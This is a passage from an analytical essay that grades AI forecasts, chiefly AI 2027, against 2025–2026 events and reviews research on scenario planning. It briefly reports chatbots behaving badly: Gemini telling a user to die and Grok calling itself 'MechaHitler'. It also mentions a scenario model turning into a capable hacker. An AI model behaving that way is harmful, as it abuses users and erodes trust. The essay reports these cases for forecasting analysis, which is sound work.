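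Erdil traced the remaining gap between his forecast and Kokotajlo's to one idea, the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI systems improve AI by using a fixed stock of chips more and more efficiently, and the loop continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Disagreement about this scenario alone could explain the gap. As an invented example, suppose both men gave an 80% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years. If Kokotajlo gave a 65% chance that the singularity would follow and Erdil gave 20%, their overall probabilities for it would be 52% and 16%.

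*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has a simple equation for the loop. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour each chip supplies, and C the number of chips. Then

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. With C fixed, growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes growth 15% faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling makes growth 13% slower, and the explosion dies out.

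The equation leaves out experiments. Suppose a research project takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for test results. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the total only from twelve months to just over six. It could shorten the wait by planning its tests more cleverly or running smaller ones, and the dispute is largely about how much time that would save.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If it is above 1, an intelligence explosion is possible on fixed chips. If it is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually stops the explosion, unless ideas get easier to find as AI improves. In that case, human researchers could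 have set off an explosion without AI.

Their first model gave an estimate of 2.58, well above 1. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought far more of it per employee, as expected if each can replace the other. The second model counted experiments close to the size of the best current AI models. As models grew, the cost of these experiments rose faster than salaries, but the companies kept paying for them. The second estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

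The same 27 data points therefore support both Kokotajlo's view and Erdil's. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing and assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Later theoretical work has not filled this gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the supply of computing power for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves it out.

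Erdil also argues that important ideas in AI often work only at large scale. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example. Large numbers of AI researchers limited to small experiments might try such an idea and discard it.

Erdil also expects a shortage of real-world data. Patel paid for a study that partly addresses this. It examined why the first stage of training improved between 2019 and 2026, and found that better data mattered more than better model designs. But most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without gathering new data from the real world. This supports Kokotajlo's case for that stage of training, but is weaker evidence about skills that AI must learn by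 acting in the world.

Erdil admitted in 2025 that his arguments against a software-only singularity were "not very strong". At the time, he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. He now gives at least as high a chance for the next three years alone, though he defined the event differently.

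### Signs that a class fits badly

Planners can't prove that a reference class is the right one, but they can say in advance what would count against it.

| Reference class | What it suggests | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Years without AGI | A chance of a few per cent at most by the end of 2029 | AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research, so coming years differ from past ones |
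| Past predictions of AI | Wide margins around any date | Forecasters in the class start getting their intermediate dates right |
| General-purpose technologies | Decades before the economy changes | Ordinary companies reorganise around AI within a few years |
| Late projects | The same events, but later | Milestones keep arriving on time or early |
| Earlier growth accelerations | Sudden change is possible, at no particular date | AI takes over much of the economy's work without faster growth |
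| The recent trend in AI | Years rather than decades | A curve fitted to older results misses the newer ones, or test scores rise while useful work does not |

A reference class can also fail before any new evidence arrives. Laplace's rule fails when applied to 1956, and a forecast depends too much on the unit if it drops from 50% to 6% when the unit changes from researcher-years to doublings.

The most useful evidence for Kokotajlo and Erdil would come from a company where AI labour grows much faster than the computing power available for experiments. For example, the labour might grow tenfold in a year while the computing power only doubles. If algorithms then improve about twice as fast as before, chips are the bottleneck and Erdil's comparison with an ordinary industry fits. If they improve five or six times as fast, AI labour is substituting for experiments, and progress before automation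 is a poor guide to progress after it. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison because the companies keep the figures private. Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for publishing them, and a government could ask companies each quarter for the computing power used for experiments, the amount of AI labour and the gain in efficiency.

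## How accurate AI 2027 and its rivals have been

*AI 2027* came out 20 months ago, so readers can now check its early chapters against events. Nobody can grade the most important chapters yet, because they take place in 2027. Other forecasters also predicted some of the events in the early chapters, so readers can compare their accuracy with that of *AI 2027*.

### Hits, misses and pace

One way to score a scenario is to list its claims and mark each as a hit or a miss. This works for predictions of a company's revenue, but many of a scenario's claims are less precise. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 AI models in ordinary use would no longer behave as alarmingly as in 2023–24, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in *AI 2027* excludes behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and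 users had partly provoked Grok. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) lists the incident as a potential counterexample but doesn't settle whether it counts. Hit-or-miss scoring also treats a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true.

The team prefers to measure the pace of progress. Forecasters write a detailed path, then check whether events are roughly following it. If so, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving along the path and adjust their later dates to match. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, a leading AI company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at publication, reached that value in October, after about six months. The simplest calculation gives a pace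 of 2/6, or one third.

AI 2027's takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, fills 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication and ending after about 32. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027, and end after about 49, in mid-2029.

This calculation assumes that events are unfolding as in the scenario, only at a different speed. If AI automated programming but got stuck on the rest of research, a multiplier could not predict when superintelligence would arrive. The calculation also assumes that the pace stays the same. Most of the speed in the 2027 chapters comes from AI improving AI, which had barely begun in 2025, so a pace measured in 2025 is weak evidence of how fast those later events would go. The team made one correction for this, expecting computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and moved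 the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The authors grade themselves

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted, and judged most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. Some of the cases behind that grading are below.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
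| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Largest training run | Growing | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

(Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year.)

The benchmark forecast clearly missed, but the size of the miss depends on the starting point. The AI Futures Project started from 72%, so the score rose by 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points, or 19% of the predicted rise. Aaron Staley, commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), put the best score at publication at about 64%, which makes the actual rise half of the predicted one. The starting points probably differ because only the first counts OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 72% before the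 public could use it.

The accuracy of *AI 2027* on time horizons depends on which prediction one grades. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five, grew at 0.66 times the pace on the graph published with *AI 2027*. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Readers had only the graph to go by. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, another commenter on tdo's page noticed that the graph showed four hours for the end of the year, and took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the team published, though the 1.04 is more relevant to how good its model was.

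How the predictions are averaged matters as much as the individual cases. The 15 numerical predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power. To keep computing power from dominating, the team averaged by category instead, a reasonable choice that lowered its own grade to 58–66%.

The August 2026 regrading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Part of this rise may come from the team dropping its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but they are still needed to judge how well the team forecasts.

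In the August regrading, the team also acknowledges several failures. The story has China's leadership pooling the country's AI research in mid-2026, but the team thinks it would have heard if this had happened. It also doubts that the leading companies' security is as good as the story predicted OpenBrain's would be by then. It counts public attention to AI as its biggest error, since the survey it had chosen showed no increase. But it found the early 2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, "very on-point", and thought the story was about right to put China six months behind.

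### Grades from outsiders

Authors who grade their own forecasts choose the questions, the data and how to average the results, so outside checks are valuable even when they are rougher. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, and concluded that reality was "weeks, not months" behind. But August was only four months after publication, so a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's 32 months to superintelligence would become 40, a delay of eight months.

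Enthusiasts also run a tracker that marks the scenario's predictions with green and red lights. Apolo finds the lights less interesting than the reasons some predictions came true and others didn't. This seems right, because a planner learns little from a green light on an easy prediction. For example, the AI Futures Project itself says that the scenario's description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true at publication.

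FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is more interesting because FutureSearch had been the most cautious contributor to the timelines supplement and had found the story far-fetched. A year later it thought many predictions were "scarily close" to reality. In *AI 2027*, for example, a model trained to write code and browse the web becomes a good hacker as a side effect. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, much as OpenBrain in the scenario keeps its best models to itself.

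The hacking example is a good match because the story includes the cause as well as the event. Another of FutureSearch's examples is much looser. In the story, the government and OpenBrain sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. In February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models. FutureSearch sees the same political logic in both, but the government in the story works closely with the leading company, while the Pentagon was trying to cut a leading company off. Readers can find parallels like this in almost any long story if they look for them after the event.

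### How the authors' dates moved

FutureSearch says it forecast a superhuman coder for 2032, though the 2025 supplement gave its date as 2033. The AI 2027 authors' median forecasts moved towards FutureSearch's date during 2025 and away from it again in 2026.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
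| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The last three rows are for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. FutureSearch also changed its forecast, but only from 2032 to 2031.

These revisions went in both directions, as one would expect from people who respond to evidence, although critics sometimes suspect that people who predict AGI just keep postponing it. The revisions were also large. Kokotajlo's median moved two years earlier between January and August, so a planner who had based a schedule on the January figure would have had to redo it twice. None of these milestones has arrived, so nobody knows which forecast in the table was the most accurate.

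### METR's findings at Anthropic

The biggest revision came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reviewed internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

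The estimate is also rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster, which they consider five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A simplified version of the comparison runs as follows. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power. If software accounts for half of it, and only software has sped up, then

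0.5 + 0.5 × (software speedup) = 1.7,

which gives a software speedup of 2.4. If software accounts for two thirds, the answer is 2.05. The story has 1.9 for the end of 2026, so reality is ahead. But with METR's lower figure of 1.4, and 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale again due to AI, the 1.7 becomes 1.3 and the software speedup only 1.45–1.6. The story had 1.5 in early 2026, so on that reading reality is most of a year behind. The available evidence doesn't rule out either answer.

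METR's central estimate surprised even the *AI 2027* team. Less than three months earlier, they had published new probabilistic forecasts, and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times faster by November. Their 2025 scenario therefore came closer to METR's estimate than their 2026 model, which had more than a year of extra data.

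The scenario's accuracy was partly luck. By February 2026 the team had decided that it had overestimated how much AI was helping with research in early 2025, and that AI's help had only reached about the estimated level by the end of that year. Research then seems to have sped up more sharply than in the scenario, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

A 4% event can happen to a good model, but it should reduce confidence in it. Suppose someone was 80% sure of the model in August, and thought that if it was wrong, the chance of such an acceleration was 40%. Their confidence should fall to

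(0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 29%.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher (one that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff) then became February 2027, but this result relies on a small share of the simulations from a model that had just failed a test. They also tried simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

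Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve two to three times faster. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the labour needed is the square of that speedup, or four to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the labour needed at very roughly ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast.

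The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought people should have expected this from what the companies were already saying about their internal progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

METR's other work also gives reason for caution. Its evaluators thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). Later in November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in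 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If this kind of judgment improves slowly, AI could keep speeding up the measurable part of research while people remain necessary for the rest, and the scenario's later events would happen late or not at all.

### The markers for the end of 2026

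The February grading named several figures that *AI 2027* or its model had for the end of 2026, including a 1.9-fold speedup of software research and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Going from 27 hours to 120 takes 2.2 doublings, or nearly eight months, so public models are at least that far behind on this marker.

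Measurement error probably doesn't explain the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3. Increasing the 27-hour horizon by that factor would bring it to only 62 hours.

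Converting the gap into months is less reliable, because doublings are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When *AI 2027* came out, the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, within the easier 2-to-30-minute range.

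The choice of tasks matters even more. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he expected AI to have a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Someone who graded *AI 2027* on such tasks could find progress far ahead of its schedule.

The other two markers are the leading company's annualised revenue, which is $55 billion in the story, and its valuation, which is $2.5 trillion. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $60 billion, so the larger had at least $30 billion. The AI Futures Project expected the leading company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At fivefold, $30 billion becomes $55 billion in four and a half months, so the revenue prediction has probably come true early. The valuation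 is more doubtful, because the leading companies were worth around $1 trillion each in the spring, close to the story's figure for April, and would have needed to reach two and a half times that by the end of December. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, which makes its valuation easier to check.

### Rivals on the same questions

The best comparison is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

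| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

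The survey and the scenario both overestimated SWE-bench scores and how much the public would care. *AI 2027* was further off on SWE-bench, since it predicted 85% by mid-2025 and no model had reached that even by December. Its revenue forecast was much better, at 10% too low for one company, while the survey's was 47% too low for three. Some of the survey's error came from a question that gave respondents outdated revenue figures. But even tripling the correct total of $6.4 billion, at the top of the growth rates many respondents used, would have given only $19.2 billion.

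One good revenue forecast doesn't show that writing scenarios improves forecasting. The authors had a few more months of news than most respondents. The respondents were also hardly sceptics, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents with longer timelines did slightly better on the survey, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

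Recognised experts have also made forecasts that were too cautious. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters and biologists drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks. Cotra, who has forecast AI for years, predicted in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software looked much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but her original forecast now looks more accurate than her later view that it was much too conservative.

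She made her estimate without a scenario, by extending the trend since 2019, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and raising the result because recent progress might be faster. The *AI 2027* model's figure for a similar quantity was far too high. An adjusted trend therefore predicted time horizons better than the scenario did, though the scenario may have predicted the overall speed of research at Anthropic better than its authors' own probabilities did.

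### Two older scenarios

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" is a harder test than *AI 2027*, because he wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had to look five years ahead. It has a good reputation. The encyclopaedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose as saying that "a number of his predictions proved prescient", but the quote omits how many predictions there were and how many failed. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that at least one failed, since AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The scenario's last year ends this month, so someone could now grade all of it.

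"Situational Awareness", a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By one count made in mid-2026, three of its eight main predictions were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. Spending on AI grew even faster than Aschenbrenner expected. He was clearly wrong that openly available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. Chinese companies released models only months behind the best American ones.

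That miss should count for more than one out of eight, because much of the essay's advice on locking down laboratories assumed that secrets would give America a lasting advantage. Some readers dispute the grade, arguing that a model a few months behind is still well behind. *AI 2027* was more accurate about the gap, putting China about six months behind. The August regrading cites an estimate of about four months, though the team suspects the gap is larger.

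### Scenarios nobody remembers

People still discuss the 2021 scenario because it did well. Many other people have written AI scenarios, and hardly anyone goes back to the ones that failed. Suppose 100 people each publish a scenario with ten checkable claims, and each claim has a 30% chance of coming true, independently of the others. Each writer has about a 1% chance of getting seven or more right, but there is a 66% chance that at least one of the 100 will. That writer will look perceptive even if nobody in the group has any special skill.

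*AI 2027* is less affected by this selection problem because Kokotajlo already had a reputation, and many people decided to watch his next forecast before they knew how it would turn out. A good result for *AI 2027* is therefore better evidence of skill than an equally good result for his 2021 forecast. The selection problem can return if readers remember the forecast of a hacking model and forget the failed forecast that China's leadership would pool its laboratories, or if graders drop old questions from the list.

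Nor do 15 numerical predictions amount to 15 separate tests. If AI progresses faster than expected, revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons all tend to come out high together. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of predictions, 15 of them contain about as much information as

15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 1.9

independent ones. *AI 2027* could have done well on all of them mainly because its authors were right about one thing, that AI would keep improving quickly.

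### A record that would favour the storytellers

Testing whether scenario writers forecast better than their rivals would require both groups to give probabilities for the same questions on the same day. *AI 2027* mostly gives single figures instead, such as a benchmark score of 85%. Someone would also have to register every scenario, including those by unknown writers, before the results were in, and compare them all with a simple extension of past trends, which beat the experts in Tetlock's early tournament.

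The number of questions is the biggest obstacle. Suppose scenario writers' Brier scores, the standard measure of forecasting error, were better by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from question to question. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 ÷ 0.05)² = 282 independent questions.

If each scenario counts as about two independent questions, researchers would need roughly 150 scenarios like *AI 2027*. Nobody will write that many about AI in the next few years, but researchers could reach that number sooner by including scenarios on unrelated subjects, such as elections, epidemics and energy prices.

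They should also ask questions that writing a scenario ought to help answer. Extending a trend is enough to forecast next year's revenue. But scenario writers have spent months thinking about causes, so they should do better on questions such as whether a company's research will speed up at least fourfold within a year of AI taking over its programming. If they do no better on those questions than people who extend trends, writing the scenario has not made them better forecasters.

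## Whether scenarios change decisions, and how

An accurate scenario doesn't help with planning if it changes no decisions. An official might read *AI 2027*, agree with most of it and submit the same budget as before. An inaccurate scenario can still be useful if it leads the official to fix a weakness that would matter in many futures, just as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit even if the building never catches fire.

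Researchers have rarely tested how scenarios affect decisions. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain that most writers on the method assert that it works but rarely give robust evidence of how its steps lead to particular results. Most experiments give people several contrasting scenarios. *AI 2027* is a single story with two endings, so the few results on single scenarios are the most relevant to it.

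### How one scenario changed experts' advice

Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops at three American transport agencies that were planning roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The agencies invited experts such as government planners and the heads of freight companies. Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one scenario, which the experts read, watched a video about and discussed in a group. The experts divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Then they answered the original questions again.

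At a port, 288 of 404 judgments about investments (71%) changed, and they tended to change in the direction the scenario suggested. Overall, 47% of the changed judgments became more favourable and 53% became less favourable. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable, and when it had found an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable.

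Discussing one imagined future for a morning therefore seems to have made experts prefer investments that suited it, even though they knew it was one of several. An official who reads only *AI 2027* may similarly come to favour measures that would help in that scenario.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. Some answers would have changed anyway, since people rarely give identical answers twice on a detailed scale. Random variation wouldn't explain the direction of the changes, but it might be explained by the fact that the same experts gave the advice and judged which investments were useful. An expert who had come to favor a railway line for an unrelated reason would probably have both recommended it more strongly and judged it more useful.

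Experts who had been completely certain changed only 37% of their judgments, partly because they couldn't become more certain. Still, the result suggests that a minister who is sure AI is mostly hype may be among the readers *AI 2027* affects least.

### Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

Supporters of scenario planning often recommend it as a cure for overconfidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, one of its best-known researchers, asked MBA students to forecast figures such as a company's market share and give a range for each. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, but the study had no control group.

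In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 people no scenario, one or two, then asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years, on subjects such as the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. People can feel surer of their best guess after thinking about a subject and still accept that the answer might be far from it. Kuhn and Sniezek, who measured uncertainty separately from confidence, found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. A planner who wants to know whether *AI 2027* has made a colleague overconfident should ask for a range of dates rather than ask how confident the colleague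 feels.

In the port workshop, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% beforehand and 81.4% after they had seen all the scenarios. But 69% of their judgments changed, as they became surer of some recommendations and less sure of others. These were yes-or-no recommendations about investments, so the result is weak evidence about whether scenarios widen the range around a forecast.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios might work through the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story makes an unlikely outcome seem more probable, so people widen their ranges to include it, which partly corrects their tendency to set ranges too narrow. Derbyshire (2023), replying to Schoemaker, agrees that Schoemaker's 1993 study did not test this idea directly. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that their similar experiment failed to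 reproduce Schoemaker's findings.

Thinking about extremes can even narrow the ranges people estimate. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker found that this could happen when people had to invent reasons for extreme outcomes and didn't believe their own reasons. Similarly, an official who finds the biological weapon in *AI 2027* absurd might become more confident that AI is safe than if they had never read the scenario.

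Scenarios made decisions worse in Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019). Sixty-eight business students forecast demand for six phones and tablets from 20 weeks of past sales, then decided how many of each to produce. Some also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. Real demand varied randomly around 125 units.

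| Information given | Average error of the forecast, in units |
|---|---|
| Past sales only | 16.9 |
| Past sales and two mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Past sales and two extreme scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software, past sales only | 10.7 |

The scenarios raised the average error by about 40% and led to worse production decisions. Students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest week's sales and discounted the other. They were also far too confident in their forecasts, with or without scenarios.

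Goodwin and colleagues generated the demand figures without using the scenarios, so the scenarios could not have improved the central forecasts. A real scenario may contain useful information, but people who follow AI face the same temptation, since they find *AI 2027* more convincing in the week after an impressive new model and a story of stagnation more convincing after a disappointing one.

Adding an opposite scenario doesn't necessarily make people's forecasts more moderate either. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people who also saw an opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts for the original one and were more confident in them. These forecasts were about what would happen within a given scenario, so the finding is compatible with the earlier evidence that a second scenario pulls people's overall forecasts too far towards it.

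### Whether the decisions were better

It is easier to show that scenarios change decisions than that they improve them. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. One group completed a full scenario process, another completed part of one, and a third was a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as "200 of 600 jobs saved" and "400 of 600 jobs lost". It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students reported this quality themselves, and people may think better of a decision because they worked harder on it.

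*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct comparison of scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that gave some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but those with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

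Robert Lempert has long argued for robust strategies and would count this as an improvement. It often is, but that depends on how likely the worst cases are. In the invented example of three AI security policies, waiting did better on average than the staged programme when the fast future had less than a 19% chance. At those odds, a scenario that persuaded a ministry to choose the staged programme would have led to a decision that was more robust but worse on average.

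Phadnis and colleagues found a similar shift towards caution at their third workshop, where 27 experts chose investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. Before considering several scenarios, the experts chose the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time. Afterwards, they chose it 50% of the time. But the workshops included a discussion of which investments were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none, a strong hint that flexibility was good. The 351 choices also came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent choices would be.

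Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that has stopped working. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to it, though the exercise helped less if they had done very well with their old strategy. But because the game rewarded switching, any technique that made players more inclined to switch, whether or not they had good reason to, would have looked effective. A fairer test would add a version of the game in which the old strategy remains the best.

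### Scenarios in real organisations

An older study that Phadnis and colleagues cite found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But this may be because successful companies have more time and money for planning.

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), who include Schoemaker and Phadnis, support scenario planning. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, they describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. The study found that many treated the work as "box-ticking", and only some could point to a concrete change in their investments, business models or handling of risk. Governments that required AI companies or ministries to write scenarios might get the same result.

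In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre became an "integrator" that connected NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the old assumptions. But they kept discussing the integrator idea, and the centre later formed new alliances and created the post of Chief Technologist.

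The NASA case suggests that a scenario can influence an organisation whose leaders have rejected it. But one of the two researchers who wrote it up had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, which gave him excellent access and perhaps some attachment to the outcome. The growth of private spaceflight might have pushed the centre in the same direction without any scenarios. Influence that takes years to appear would also be of little use to a government if AI progressed as fast as in *AI 2027*.

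*Looking back on looking forward*, a review by the European Environment Agency, warns that even well-made scenarios may not affect policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the people concerned or have no secure place in the organisation that should use them. *AI 2027* is at a disadvantage on the last point because an outside group wrote it and no ministry is responsible for acting on it.

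### Tabletop exercises

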